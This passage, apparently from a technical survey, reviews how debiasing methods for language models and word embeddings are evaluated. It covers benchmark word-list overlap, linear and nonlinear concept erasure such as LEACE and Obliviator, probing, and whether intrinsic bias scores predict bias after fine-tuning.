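In *Debiasing should be Good and Bad*, Morabito, Kabbara and Emami (2023) gave Self-Debias, the survey's strongest method, instructions that shouldn't help, to find out why it lowers scores. Self-Debias makes a word less likely if a description of bad text makes that word more likely. They used GPT-2 Large to continue 1,200 prompts known to produce toxic text, and an automatic tool scored the results for six kinds of undesirable language, such as threats and profanity.

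| Description given to Self-Debias | Average rate of undesirable language |
|---|---|
| No debiasing | 22.2% |
| Original, such as "rude, disrespectful" | 9.7% |
| Opposite, such as "polite, respectful" | 13.0% |
| Random characters | 15.8% |
| Blank | 19.0% |

The opposite description reduced undesirable language by 42%, even though it should have suppressed polite words and made the text worse. Random characters achieved half the reduction of the original description. The original worked best, so the wording matters, but much of the benefit seems to come simply from changing the model's probabilities.

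Morabito and colleagues compared Self-Debias with their own method, which asks the model to be polite. Their method passed the check with GPT-3, where the opposite request raised undesirable language from 11.9% to 32.6%. It failed with GPT-2, so the result depends on the model as well as the method.

They didn't test CDA, dropout, INLP or SentDebias. The check can't apply to dropout, which has no instructions to change. The other three methods use word lists, which have no obvious opposite because swapping "he" for "she" already includes the reverse swap. But a researcher could replace the list with irrelevant pairs such as table/chair. If CDA lowered a gender score as much with those pairs as with he/she, swapping gender words would not be the cause of the drop.

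Two earlier experiments come close to this control: Webster and colleagues' same-gender name swaps, and the random projections that replaced INLP's later rounds on word embeddings. Both suggest that part of the measured improvement doesn't depend on the targeted attribute. Liang and colleagues report no such control for SentDebias.

### Words that appear in both the method and the test

CDA, SentDebias and INLP use a list of group words, and so does SEAT. In the survey, the lists for religion are nearly the same.

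| Religion | In both lists | Only in SEAT | Only in the debiasing list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christianity | church, bible, christian, christianity, priest | cross | christians |
| Islam | mosque, muslim, islam, imam | star and crescent, koran | muslims, quran |
| Judaism | synagogue, torah, jewish, judaism, rabbi | star of david | jews |

Of SEAT's 18 religious terms, 14 are also on the debiasing list, or 15 if "koran" and "quran" count as the same word. The survey gives man, he, him, woman, she and her as examples of gender test words, and all six are on the debiasing list.

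The formula for SEAT shows why this matters. Scale every vector to length 1, and let ā and b̄ be the averages for the two groups' words. The association of a concept t is then

s(t, A, B) = t · (ā − b̄)

The test therefore depends on a single direction, the difference between the two averages. A method that estimates this direction from the same words and removes it will bring every association close to 0, apart from the effects of rescaling. The result gives little information about words on neither list, such as "hijab" or "Ramadan". SentDebias and INLP don't match the test this closely, because they estimate their directions from natural sentences rather than SEAT's templates.

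If the methods had mainly learned the test's words, they should do best on tests that use those words. SEAT's gender tests can check this because half of them use first names, which are not on the survey's list. The table gives BERT's average absolute effect sizes, calculated from the survey's results.

| BERT | Tests with gender words | Tests with first names |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.33 | 0.91 |
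| CDA | 0.43 | 1.01 |
| Dropout | 0.44 | 1.08 |
| INLP | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| SentDebias | 0.45 | 0.42 |

INLP and SentDebias did much better on the names than on the listed words, which is the opposite of what fitting to the list would produce, although the names also had stronger associations to remove. On religion, dropout, which uses no list, lowered BERT's average effect size by 23%, compared with 11% for SentDebias and 7% for INLP. The overlap between the word lists and the tests makes it possible to fit a method to the test, but it doesn't explain these results. The clearest sign of such fitting is still Webster and colleagues' BERT experiment, where CDA helped with listed words but hardly with names.

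The survey's debiasing list for race has words such as "black" and "africa", but Blodgett and colleagues found that most of StereoSet's race items name a country or nationality, such as Eritrea or Jordan. CDA with this list never swaps "Eritrean" for another word. The weak results for race may partly reflect this mismatch.

### Groups that the tests leave out

A group that appears in neither the debiasing list nor the test can't affect the score. Yogarajan, Dobbie and Gouk (2023) make this point about Māori, the indigenous people of New Zealand, in *Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*. When they gave GPT-2 the opening "Two brown Māori men", it continued with a story about an arrest, while for "Two white kiwi men" it described people who are good at hunting and active in helping their community. These single examples illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is, and the study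 measures no bias scores.

Yogarajan and colleagues rule out StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs for New Zealand because both rely on material from American crowdworkers and collecting a local equivalent would take too much data. SEAT is easier to adapt, since it needs only new word sets, such as common Māori and Pākehā names. (Pākehā are New Zealanders who are not Māori, usually those of European descent.)

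Yogarajan and colleagues also suggest new word lists for debiasing, which show how much local judgement the task requires. One set is Māori/kiwi/Asia. "Kiwi" is a colloquial word for any New Zealander, so swapping it with "Māori" treats Māori as if they were not New Zealanders. The set also mixes two groups of people with a continent. The researchers say that measuring bias properly will require new datasets annotated by experts.

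### Whether flawed tests can still rank models

One defence of these benchmarks is that they can rank models without perfect items. Random errors should largely cancel out over hundreds of items, and a constant error, such as a general preference for common words, should cancel out when researchers compare two versions of the same model.

StereoSet's overall score gives this defence some support. Suppose each item's result varied from seed to seed independently of the other items. The standard deviation of the overall score could then be at most

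√(57.4 × 42.6 / 4226) = 0.8

where 4,226 is the number of items that Aribandi and colleagues used. The actual figure was 0.7. They also trained BERT Large five times, and its average of 59.0 was 1.6 points above that of BERT-base, a gap of more than three standard errors. StereoSet can therefore rank the two models reliably, although BERT Large may score higher partly because it is better at predicting text.

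CrowS-Pairs does worse, with an actual standard deviation of 2.8 points when the same formula gives a maximum of 1.3 for its 1,508 pairs. Changing the seed must therefore move many items in the same direction, perhaps by making one group's words more likely in general. Adding more items of the same kind would not remove this error.

The defence is weakest for debiasing methods, because they change things that must stay constant for it to hold. CDA alters how often the model sees each group word, continued pretraining changes which words it expects, and projections can damage its ability to predict text. Any of these can move a stereotype score without changing how the model treats the groups relative to each other, so a difference of a few points is not enough to rank one method above another. A larger difference is more convincing if the model still predicts text as well as before and the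 score for a control group doesn't fall by the same amount, but the survey did not include control groups.

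## Whether the removed information can be recovered

Researchers can also judge a debiasing method without a stereotype benchmark. They take the debiased vectors and try to recover the information that the method should have removed.

### Debiased words that still cluster by gender

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tried this on two sets of debiased word embeddings. One came from Hard-Debias, which subtracts the gender direction from words that should be neutral. The other, GN-GloVe, came from a method that trains new embeddings and pushes gender information into the last number of each vector, which the user can then drop. Gonen and Goldberg left out words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother" and "queen". They labelled the remaining words male or female by their position on the he–she axis before debiasing, then looked for traces of those labels afterwards:

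- Clustering. An algorithm called k-means split the 500 most male and 500 most female words into two groups of similar vectors. The score is the share of words whose group matches their label.
- Neighbours. As in the later INLP experiments, they correlated a word's number of male-labelled neighbours with its original position on the axis. They did this for all the words and for names of professions.
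- Classification. A support vector machine that can draw curved boundaries learned the labels of 1,000 words and predicted those of 4,000 others.

| Test | Original embedding | Hard-Debias | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Neighbours, all words (correlation) | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Neighbours, professions (correlation) | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
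| Classifier accuracy | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

Associations also remained significant in both debiased embeddings on three WEAT tests that use first names, although one Hard-Debias result was borderline (p = 0.047).

Gender associations can still be recovered because subtracting one direction out of 300 changes how close a word is to "he" and "she" but hardly changes the distances between other words. After debiasing, "nurse" is no longer closer to explicitly female words than to explicitly male ones, but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction is a way to measure a word's gender association but "does not determine it". They worry more about links between stereotyped words than about links to words like "she", because a system that screens CVs could learn to favour men from stereotyped words even if the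 CVs contained no pronouns.

The results are somewhat hard to interpret because the words labeled most female and most male differ in topic as well as in gender. The most female words included "bra", "breastfeeding" and "petite", and the most male ones included "rookie", "training camp" and "journeyman". Many of these words would form separate clusters even in an embedding without stereotypes. The tests show that most of the old pattern survived debiasing, but they don't measure how much of it is prejudice.

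### When a linear model can't find an attribute

Later methods, including INLP, aimed to defeat every linear classifier instead of removing one chosen direction. *LEACE* proves exactly what this takes. For vectors X and an attribute Z, these two statements are equivalent:

- For every convex loss, no linear predictor of Z from X has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess.
- Every group has the same mean vector, so E[X | Z = j] = E[X] for every group j.

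A loss is convex if the loss at the average of several scores is never higher than the average of their losses. The logistic loss, which most linear classifiers minimise, is convex.

Equal group means imply guardedness. A linear predictor gives each vector x the score a · x + b, so if the groups have the same mean μ, they also have the same average score, a · μ + b. Because the loss is convex, replacing every score in a group with that average can't raise the group's average loss. After the replacement, every vector has the same score, so the linear predictor was no better than a constant guess.

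If the two means differ, a linear predictor can always achieve a lower logistic loss than the best constant guess. One such predictor adds to that guess a small enough multiple, with the right sign, of each vector's position along the line through the two means.

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is also the name of the method that makes the means equal. For two groups, let δ be the difference between their means, μ the overall mean and Σ the covariance matrix of the vectors. If Σ is invertible, the formula simplifies to

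r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)] / [δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ]

The operation reduces the difference between the two group means from δ to 0. Of all the linear operations that equalise the means, it moves the vectors by the smallest average squared distance.

Mean Projection, the one-step alternative to INLP, also removes the direction δ, but it subtracts a different amount than LEACE does. Suppose δ = (1, 0), the overall mean is (0, 0), and the two numbers in each vector have variances of 2 and 1 and a covariance of 1. Mean Projection sets the first number to 0, so (3, 1) becomes (0, 1). LEACE replaces the first number with the value predicted from the second, so (3, 1) becomes (1, 1). The average squared change is 2 for Mean Projection and 1 for LEACE.

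### Four points with equal means

Two groups can have equal means and still be distinguishable. Suppose two men have the vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and two women have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both means are (0, 0), so LEACE would leave the vectors unchanged.

A linear model minimizes its logistic loss by giving everyone a 50% chance of being male, for a loss of ln 2 = 0.69. The linear rule "male if x₁ + x₂ > 1" still classifies three of the four people correctly, missing only the man at (−1, −1). This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about loss, not accuracy. A model that uses x₁ + x₂ − 1 as its score has an average logistic loss of 1.00, which is worse than giving everyone a 50% chance, because it assigns the man at (−1, −1) a very low probability of being male.

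These vectors are therefore linearly guarded under the definition in *LEACE*, but not under the one Ravfogel and colleagues gave for INLP, because a linear classifier can beat the 50% accuracy of always guessing the majority class.

A nonlinear model can classify all four people correctly, because the product x₁x₂ is 1 for both men and −1 for both women. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example with yes/no variables. If one variable is "yes" exactly when two others differ, it can have zero covariance with each of them, even though the two together determine it completely.

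This matters for BERT because the part that turns a final hidden state into word scores is nonlinear. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, applies GELU, rescales the result and multiplies it by a second matrix. GELU multiplies a number by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below it. If one unit in this part computes x₁ + x₂ and another computes −(x₁ + x₂), their outputs after GELU add up to 1.91 for each man and 0 for each woman, so the second matrix can recover gender directly.

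Even perfect linear erasure of gender from BERT's final hidden states would not guarantee that its word predictions don't depend on gender. In their survey, Meade and colleagues fitted INLP and SentDebias to the average of each sentence's hidden states, which gives an even weaker guarantee. Equal means across gender groups for those averages don't imply equal means for the hidden state at a masked word.

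GPT-2 computes its word scores from its final hidden states with a single matrix, so linear erasure at that point equalises each word's average score between sentences about men and sentences about women. The word's average probability can still differ, because softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, is nonlinear. Suppose a word has only one competitor, and its score minus the competitor's is −4 or 0 equally often in sentences about men and always −2 in sentences about women. The average difference is −2 in both cases, but the word's average probability is 26% in sentences about men and 12% in sentences about women.

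### What nonlinear probes recover

A small neural network recovered gender from word vectors with 85.0% accuracy after INLP. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) reports that neural-network probes recovered gender even more accurately after LEACE. Its data include BERT vectors for the *Bias in Bios* biographies and vectors for tweets in African American or Standard American English, using dialect as a proxy for race.

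| Vectors and attribute | Untreated | After LEACE | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe words, gender | 100.0% | 96.3% | 50.0% |
| BERT biographies, gender | 99.4% | 98.6% | 53.5% |
| Tweets, race | 88.0% | 84.5% | 50.0% |

LEACE removed one of BERT's 768 dimensions, and profession accuracy fell from 80.0% to 79.8%. Accuracy barely fell, and the removed information is easy to recover, because the method changes very little.

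Some linear operations can even make an attribute easier to recover. *Oracle LEACE*, a post by EleutherAI, the research group behind the LEACE software, describes a version that uses each person's true label to edit their vector, and warns that this can increase the information available to nonlinear models. For example, suppose three men score 0, 0 and 3, and three women all score 0. If we shift each group so that its mean equals the overall mean of 0.5, the men score −0.5, −0.5 and 2.5, and the women all score 0.5. A score of 0 could originally belong to either group, but after the shift each person's gender can be determined from their score.

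### The cost of preventing nonlinear recovery

To stop every possible model from recovering an attribute, a method must give the groups the same distribution, not just the same mean. Saillenfest and Lemberger measure the difference between two distributions with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It relies on a similarity function,

k(x, x′) = exp(−|x − x′|² / 2σ²)

which is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. The squared discrepancy is

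MMD² = (average k between two men) + (average k between two women) − 2 × (average k between a man and a woman)

It is 0 only if the two distributions are the same. In the four-point example, with σ² = 2, it is 0.57 + 0.57 − 2 × 0.37 = 0.40, so it detects a difference that the means don't show. (These averages allow the same person to be drawn twice.)

LEOPARD searches the projections that keep a chosen number of dimensions for the one with the smallest discrepancy. It worked best when run after LEACE. The results below are for the vectors BERT produces from biographies.

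| Dimensions kept | Gender recovered | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 768 (untreated) | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| 767 (LEACE alone) | 98.6% | 79.8% |
| 600 | 86.3% | 76.7% |
| 350 | 67.4% | 72.7% |
| 250 | 59.7% | 70.1% |
| 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |

Bringing gender recovery to within three points of chance lowered profession accuracy by more than 14 points. Hiding race in the tweets reduced accuracy much less. KRaM, an older method that edits vectors with a neural network, lowered race recovery to 53.7%, while sentiment accuracy fell from 75.8% to 73.9%.

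Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, aim for full statistical independence between the vectors and the attribute. They measure dependence by looking for any smooth function of the vector that covaries with the attribute, such as x₁x₂ in the four-point example. Their method, Obliviator, trains a network to shrink all these covariances while preserving the vector's other information. It then rearranges the output to make the useful information easier to find, and repeats both steps.

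Akbari and colleagues train several nonlinear probes to predict the attribute and report the most successful one. With the best older method, the probe's accuracy was still 12 to 14 points above chance on versions of BERT fine-tuned for a task, depending on the dataset, and 8 to 12 points above chance on BERT without fine-tuning. With Obliviator, it fell to chance in every case.

The amount of information recovered also depends heavily on the probe. Using biographies and BERT without fine-tuning, Saillenfest and Lemberger could predict gender with accuracy only 5 points above chance after one older method, FaRM, and 3 points above after KRaM. Akbari and colleagues tested both methods too, but could still predict gender 8 points above chance after even the best older method. A probe's accuracy is a lower limit on what someone could recover, so a low figure, including Obliviator's chance-level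 results, may only mean that the probe was weak.

Fully erasing gender reduced profession accuracy by different amounts in different models. GPT-2's results closely matched BERT's, but with DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, a much larger model, Obliviator hid gender with only a mild loss of profession accuracy, provided it could use the profession labels during erasure. Akbari and colleagues take this as a strong sign that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned and not necessarily an inherent link between gender and profession.

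Part of the trade-off is unavoidable, however, if the attribute and the task are correlated. Suppose there are equal numbers of men and women, and that 80% of the men and 20% of the women are surgeons, while the rest are nurses. A classifier whose predictions are independent of gender must label the same share of men and women as surgeons. If that share is 50%, the classifier must mislabel at least 30% of the men as nurses and 30% of the women as surgeons, so its accuracy can't exceed 70%. No other share allows higher accuracy. The tweet data that Saillenfest and Lemberger used were balanced by race and sentiment, which helps explain why hiding race reduced accuracy so little.

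### Keeping the task information

Equal means determine which directions a linear method must remove, but not what it does with the rest of the vector. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, use this freedom to protect a chosen task. Their method, SPLINCE, finds the linear operation P that changes the vectors least while meeting two conditions:

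P Cov(x, attribute) = 0

P Cov(x, task) = Cov(x, task)

The first condition makes the attribute linearly guarded, and the second leaves the linear relationship between the vectors and the task label unchanged.

Suppose the two numbers in each vector are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Suppose also that the covariance with gender points along (1, 0) and the covariance with profession along (0.6, 0.8). LEACE turns a vector (a, b) into (0, b), which removes the gender direction but also changes the profession direction from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 0.8). SPLINCE turns (a, b) into (0.75b, b), which also removes the gender direction but leaves (0.6, 0.8) unchanged.

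Both outputs contain the same information, b. Holstege and colleagues prove that two projections that remove the same directions therefore lead to identical predictions when a new linear classifier is trained on each projection's output without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). The proof assumes a loss with a unique minimum. For gender with two groups, LEACE, Mean Projection and SPLINCE all remove the same single direction, so the choice between them does not affect the predictions of classifiers trained this way.

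The choice does matter if the next layer is not retrained. A fixed layer that adds the two numbers would output b after LEACE and 1.75b after SPLINCE. The last layer of a language model is usually left fixed, because retraining it takes a lot of computing power and data. The choice also matters if the new classifier is regularised. Holstege and colleagues report that SPLINCE improved fairness in this case, on a heavily imbalanced version of the biography task. In language models, it removed stereotypes while preserving related factual information. SPLINCE offers no more protection than LEACE against nonlinear recovery.

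### Gender differences within a profession

Ravfogel and colleagues trained each INLP classifier on members of a single profession because hiding gender from linear classifiers overall can leave it detectable within professions. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li et al., 2026) proves that this leakage is often unavoidable. If a binary task label and a binary attribute are associated, a representation can't hide the attribute from linear classifiers both overall and within each task class unless it loses its linear information about the task.

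The example of surgeons and nurses shows why. Let each person's vector consist of a profession number (1 for surgeons, 0 for nurses) and a gender number (1 for men, −1 for women). The men's mean is (0.8, 1) and the women's is (0.2, −1), so the difference is (0.6, 2). Removing that direction leaves one number per person, which is proportional to

profession − 0.3 × gender

| Person | Profession number before | Number left after erasure |
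|---|---|---|
| Male surgeon | 1 | 0.7 |
| Female surgeon | 1 | 1.3 |
| Male nurse | 0 | −0.3 |
| Female nurse | 0 | 0.3 |

Men now average 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × (−0.3) = 0.5, and women average 0.2 × 1.3 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.5, so gender is linearly guarded overall. But within each profession, the number separates men from women perfectly. The original profession number didn't differ between male and female surgeons, so the erasure introduced this difference.

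It could also lead to unequal errors. Suppose a classifier labels everyone above 0.5 a surgeon, and real vectors contain some random noise. Male surgeons, at 0.7, would fall below the cut-off more often than female surgeons, at 1.3. The classifier would have a TPR gap in favour of women, although no linear model could predict gender from the data as a whole.

The alternative is to drop only the gender number. Male and female surgeons would then look the same, but anyone who guessed that surgeons are men and nurses are women would still be right 80% of the time. He and colleagues argue that this inference is acceptable because anyone who knows a person's profession can make it anyway. Their method, TC-LEACE, therefore removes the differences in means within each task class and leaves the overall difference alone. SPLINCE instead keeps the task signal and prevents linear prediction of the attribute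 overall, so when the two are associated, the attribute must remain partly linearly predictable within task classes.

He and colleagues tested these ideas on images, not text, by applying LEACE to four vision models and 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces. In all four models, information about the erased attribute remained within task classes. Audits that ignored the task class missed more of this information when the two attributes in a pair were more strongly associated.

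Another experiment used chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the sensitive attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube. After LEACE, the tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, even though an attacker with only the vectors did worse overall at detecting tubes than someone who guessed from the diagnosis. TC-LEACE restored most of the diagnostic performance lost with LEACE, and the tubes remained about as detectable within each diagnosis.

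### What a successful probe has found

Kumar and colleagues emphasise that a probe can also learn any feature correlated with the attribute it is meant to predict. A probe that predicts gender may therefore not have found gender itself: if most surgeons in the data are men, it can partly succeed by recognising surgeons.

That is why INLP can delete task information along with the attribute, and why a high recovery figure may overstate how much of the attribute is left. But correlation with profession probably doesn't explain the 98.6% recovery from BERT's representations of biographies, because nearly every profession would have to be almost entirely male or female. A researcher could check this by testing the probe separately within each profession.

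Kumar and colleagues add that changing the input text can avoid the problem for simple attributes, where changing the words captures the whole difference. CDA relies on such changes, which work for pronouns. But no word list can turn the way people write about female surgeons into the way they write about male surgeons.

Accuracy also doesn't show how easily the probe can extract the information. *Minimum description length* probing measures this as the number of bits needed to send someone the labels when both sides have the vectors. The probe trains on a small batch of labels, predicts the next batch, trains on both, and so on. Each label takes few bits if the probe predicted it confidently and many if it didn't. If 1,000 gender labels would take 1,000 bits without the vectors and 200 with them, the compression rate is 5. A rate near 1 means that the vectors hardly help predict the labels.

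On 100,000 biographies, Saillenfest and Lemberger found that LEACE increased the description length for gender nearly sixfold, from 2.7 to 15.7 kilobits. Sending each label as one bit would take 100 kilobits. Gender was therefore harder to learn after LEACE but still easy to find with enough examples, since the probe's final accuracy fell by less than one point.

### Whether a model uses what a probe can recover

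Information that can be recovered from a model's vectors does not necessarily affect the model's decisions. A probe is trained to predict gender, but a classifier trained to predict professions may not use the gender information that the probe finds. How much the remaining information matters depends partly on how the vectors are used.

Linear erasure can be enough if the next step is simple. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2025) used LEACE to remove language or source from document vectors, then compared the vectors to find similar documents. In one multilingual collection, the matching document was the top result in 83% of searches, up from 18%. This is stronger evidence of success than a lower bias score, because random damage to the vectors wouldn't help find the right document. Fan and colleagues also found no loss of performance on standard search tests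 with other data. However, language was unusually easy to target. For Swiss court summaries in German and French, the direction of greatest variation separated the two languages almost perfectly.

In the tweet experiment, Saillenfest and Lemberger used a neural network to classify sentiment. Before LEACE, the share of tweets it labelled happy differed by about 13 percentage points between the two dialects. After LEACE, the difference was about 8.5 points, even though a probe could still identify the dialect 84.5% of the time. Linear information about dialect had therefore contributed to the difference. The remaining difference may come from nonlinear information about dialect or from other features that vary between the two sets of tweets.

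*How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) compared the compression rate for gender with several measures of task-level bias. Models from which gender was easier to extract tended to be more biased, and the compression rate tracked bias much more reliably than an association test based on WEAT. The study concludes that if debiasing improves the task-level measures but not the compression rate, the language model inside the system is still biased. It also notes that earlier research on a different type of bias found the opposite pattern, in which debiasing made the biased information easier to extract. Easy extraction of gender is therefore a useful warning sign of bias, but the correlation doesn't prove that a model uses the information.

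Intervening on the model gives more direct evidence. If a model relies on some information, removing it should change the model's output more than removing an equal amount of something else. *LEACE* describes concept scrubbing, a procedure that erases a concept from every layer of a language model as it processes text. In *LEACE*, removing part-of-speech information this way worsened the models' word predictions more than removing random subspaces did, so the models had been using that information.

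The same comparison would work for gender in a system built on BERT. Researchers would erase gender from every layer of one copy, erase random subspaces of the same size from a second copy, and count how many decisions changed in each. They could also test the system before and after debiasing by swapping "he" and "she" in its input. If the swap changed its decisions as often after debiasing as before, the system would still be just as sensitive to those words, regardless of whether a probe could recover gender.

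## Bias in downstream tasks after fine-tuning

Developers usually debias a pretrained model before they fine-tune it, and fine-tuning can undo the debiasing. It changes the weights that CDA or dropout adjusted and shifts the hidden states away from the directions that SentDebias or INLP would remove. The labelled examples may also contain stereotypes, which even an unbiased model would learn.

### Models that relearn less

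The best evidence that debiasing survives fine-tuning comes from Webster and colleagues. They trained three versions of BERT Large (the released model, their CDA model and their dropout model) on STS-B, a sentence-similarity task. They first kept BERT frozen and used it only to supply vectors. Then they unfroze every layer and tracked accuracy and the gender correlation as training continued. In the released model, accuracy and the correlation rose together, so it picked up the gender pattern while it learned the task. The correlation stayed lower in both debiased models.

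Webster and colleagues also froze some of BERT Large's 24 layers during fine-tuning, which preserves more of the pretrained model. Both debiased models had lower correlations than the released model no matter how many layers were frozen, and the CDA model had the lowest. Freezing more than 16 layers of the dropout model lowered its correlation further, but its accuracy gradually declined. They conclude that developers should be able to debias a model once and keep the benefit in any number of tasks.

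STS-B is limited evidence for this conclusion. Its test sentences express gender through words such as "man" and "woman", which CDA had swapped. Both methods also lowered the correlation in coreference, but for that task the researchers froze BERT and trained only a small network on top, so BERT could not relearn gender correlations. They fine-tuned the whole model on *Bias in Bios*, but neither method reduced the slope of the TPR gaps. So of the two tasks in which BERT could relearn gender correlations, only STS-B showed a benefit.

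*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) also reports that debiasing can carry over, using a different method. Its method debiases a model during fine-tuning on one or more labelled tasks, then replaces the final classification layer and fine-tunes the model on a new task without further debiasing. The tasks were hate speech detection, toxicity detection, predicting occupations from biographies, and coreference, all of which had known biases that the debiasing could target. By contrast, CDA and dropout act on general word prediction, before anyone has chosen a task.

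### Whether intrinsic scores predict task-level bias

Most debiasing papers report intrinsic scores and assume that task-level bias will change with them. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested this assumption on two kinds of static word embeddings, word2vec and fastText. They made each embedding less biased or more biased, measured its bias with WEAT, trained a system on it, and measured the system's bias.

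They changed the embedding's bias either by removing up to 5% of its training text, choosing stereotypical sentences to reduce bias or anti-stereotypical ones to increase it, or by moving the finished vectors, for example bringing "she" closer to "analyst" and farther from "housekeeper". They avoided projection methods like Hard-Debias, which leave the clusters of gendered words intact, because they expected such methods to change the WEAT score without changing bias in the task.

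The tasks were coreference in English and hate speech detection in English and Spanish. In the coreference sentence "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming," the pronoun refers to the farmer, but a biased system is more likely to miss this when the pronoun is "she" than when it is "he". For each task, the researchers compared precision and recall between groups. They tested 32 combinations of task, embedding type, WEAT test and fairness measure, training hundreds of systems in all. WEAT and task-level bias had a moderately high correlation in a handful of conditions, but no correlation or a negative one in most.

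The result shows that a WEAT score can't replace a test of the finished system. It is weaker evidence against debiasing, because WEAT may have measured the wrong associations. The English WEAT tests covered careers, family, mathematics, science and the arts, which have little to do with whether a tweet about women is abusive.

*Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with WEAT tests built from the words in the task-level tests. The correlation was now moderate to high for coreference but still weak or absent for hate speech, so mismatched words explain part of the original result. The paper still warns against replacing the coreference test with WEAT, because WEAT might underestimate the bias.

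Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues doubt that a more complex model would make the link between bias in embeddings and bias in downstream tasks more reliable. They froze the embeddings while training each system, which should have made it easier for a change in the embeddings to affect the output. Fine-tuning BERT can change the embeddings too.

### Task data against pretrained bias

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested what they call the bias transfer hypothesis, the idea that a model's pretrained biases carry over into its behaviour on a task. They fine-tuned RoBERTa for text classification and found that reducing bias in the pretrained model may not help after fine-tuning. Curating the fine-tuning data was more promising.

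However, Steed and colleagues also report that simple changes to how often words occur together in the fine-tuning data were ineffective once a model had been pretrained, so pretraining still mattered. For example, a developer might even out how often a group's name appears in comments labelled toxic, but a pretrained model already has associations with that name and may still treat the group unequally.

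*How Far Can It Go?* directly compares debiasing a model before fine-tuning with debiasing the fine-tuning data. It uses the CDA models that Webster and colleagues trained, so it also tests whether those models' resistance to relearning bias extends to other tasks. The tasks were detecting toxic online comments and predicting professions from biographies, using the seven professions with the highest share of women and the seven with the highest share of men. The study also fine-tuned models on task data with added copies in which gender words and names were swapped.

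Besides the TPR gap, the study measured how much swapping the gender words in a test example changed the prediction. The table gives the results for BERT Large, and 0 is ideal in every column.

| Treatment | Biographies, TPR gap | Biographies, change after swap | Comments, TPR gap | Comments, change after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.135 | 0.051 | 0.044 | 0.116 |
| CDA before fine-tuning | 0.132 | 0.047 | 0.055 | 0.115 |
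| SentDebias | 0.132 | 0.007 | 0.074 | 0.069 |
| Swapped copies in the task data | 0.122 | 0.008 | 0.027 | 0.010 |
| CDA and swapped copies | 0.116 | 0.007 | 0.026 | 0.008 |

Neither CDA nor SentDebias reduced the TPR gap by more than 0.003 on biographies, and both increased it on comments. Changing the task data worked better. On biographies, it narrowed the gap from 0.135 to 0.122. That difference is smaller than the error margins of 0.02 to 0.03, but ALBERT Large showed a similar one, from 0.138 to 0.121. On comments, adding swapped copies narrowed the gap by more than a third in BERT and by about half in ALBERT.

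After SentDebias, replacing "he" with "she" in a biography hardly changed the classifier's prediction, because the projection had removed the gender direction from the vector the classifier received. The TPR gap remained because biographies of men and women differ in more than their pronouns. For instance, if female surgeons write less about operations, a classifier that ignores pronouns can still miss a larger share of them than of male surgeons.

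The study also trained a probe to tell explicitly female words from explicitly male ones by their hidden states, then tested it on words such as "nurse" and "engineer" in sentences without gender words. With untreated BERT, the probe assigned 78% of these words to the stereotypical gender. After SentDebias, it still did so for 76%, but its average confidence was 0.02 away from an even split, down from 0.20. A later layer can amplify such a small difference. For example, if every stereotypically female word scores 0.52 and every stereotypically male word 0.48, a cut-off at 0.50 separates them perfectly.

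*How Far Can It Go?* criticises how Steed and colleagues tested SentDebias. They compared the probabilities the model gives to words like "he" and "she" in a sentence about a profession. The projection acts on the vector from which the model predicts those words, so it makes their probabilities more equal without changing what earlier layers encode about the profession. The drop in pretrained bias may therefore have been smaller than it looked, which would make the lack of an effect after fine-tuning less surprising. But *How Far Can It Go?* also used other tests and reached much the same conclusion.

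### Associations and errors can be independent

Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) argue in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* that association bias and empirical fairness are independent. Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026) cite the paper in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* as finding weak or negligible correlations between intrinsic and task-level bias in fine-tuned models.

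An invented classifier shows how this can happen. It labels someone a surgeon if their score is above 1, where

score = evidence in the biography + gender term

Suppose the gender term is 0.5 for men and −0.5 for women, so the model associates surgery with men. If the evidence in every surgeon's biography adds 3 to the score, male surgeons score 3.5 and female surgeons score 2.5. The classifier labels them all as surgeons, so the TPR gap is 0.

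If the gender term is 0 for everyone, but 85 of 100 male surgeons and 70 of 100 female surgeons write biographies with enough evidence to pass the cut-off, the TPR gap is −0.15 even though the association is gone. An association affects the gap only when it moves people across the cut-off, and the groups can pass at different rates for other reasons.

### Less recoverable information, less equal treatment

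A system's errors can likewise fail to match the information in its vectors. In *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) compared INLP with adversarial training on the dialect-labelled tweets from the original INLP experiment. They trained on that experiment's most skewed setting, in which dialect alone predicts sentiment 80% of the time, and tested on balanced data.

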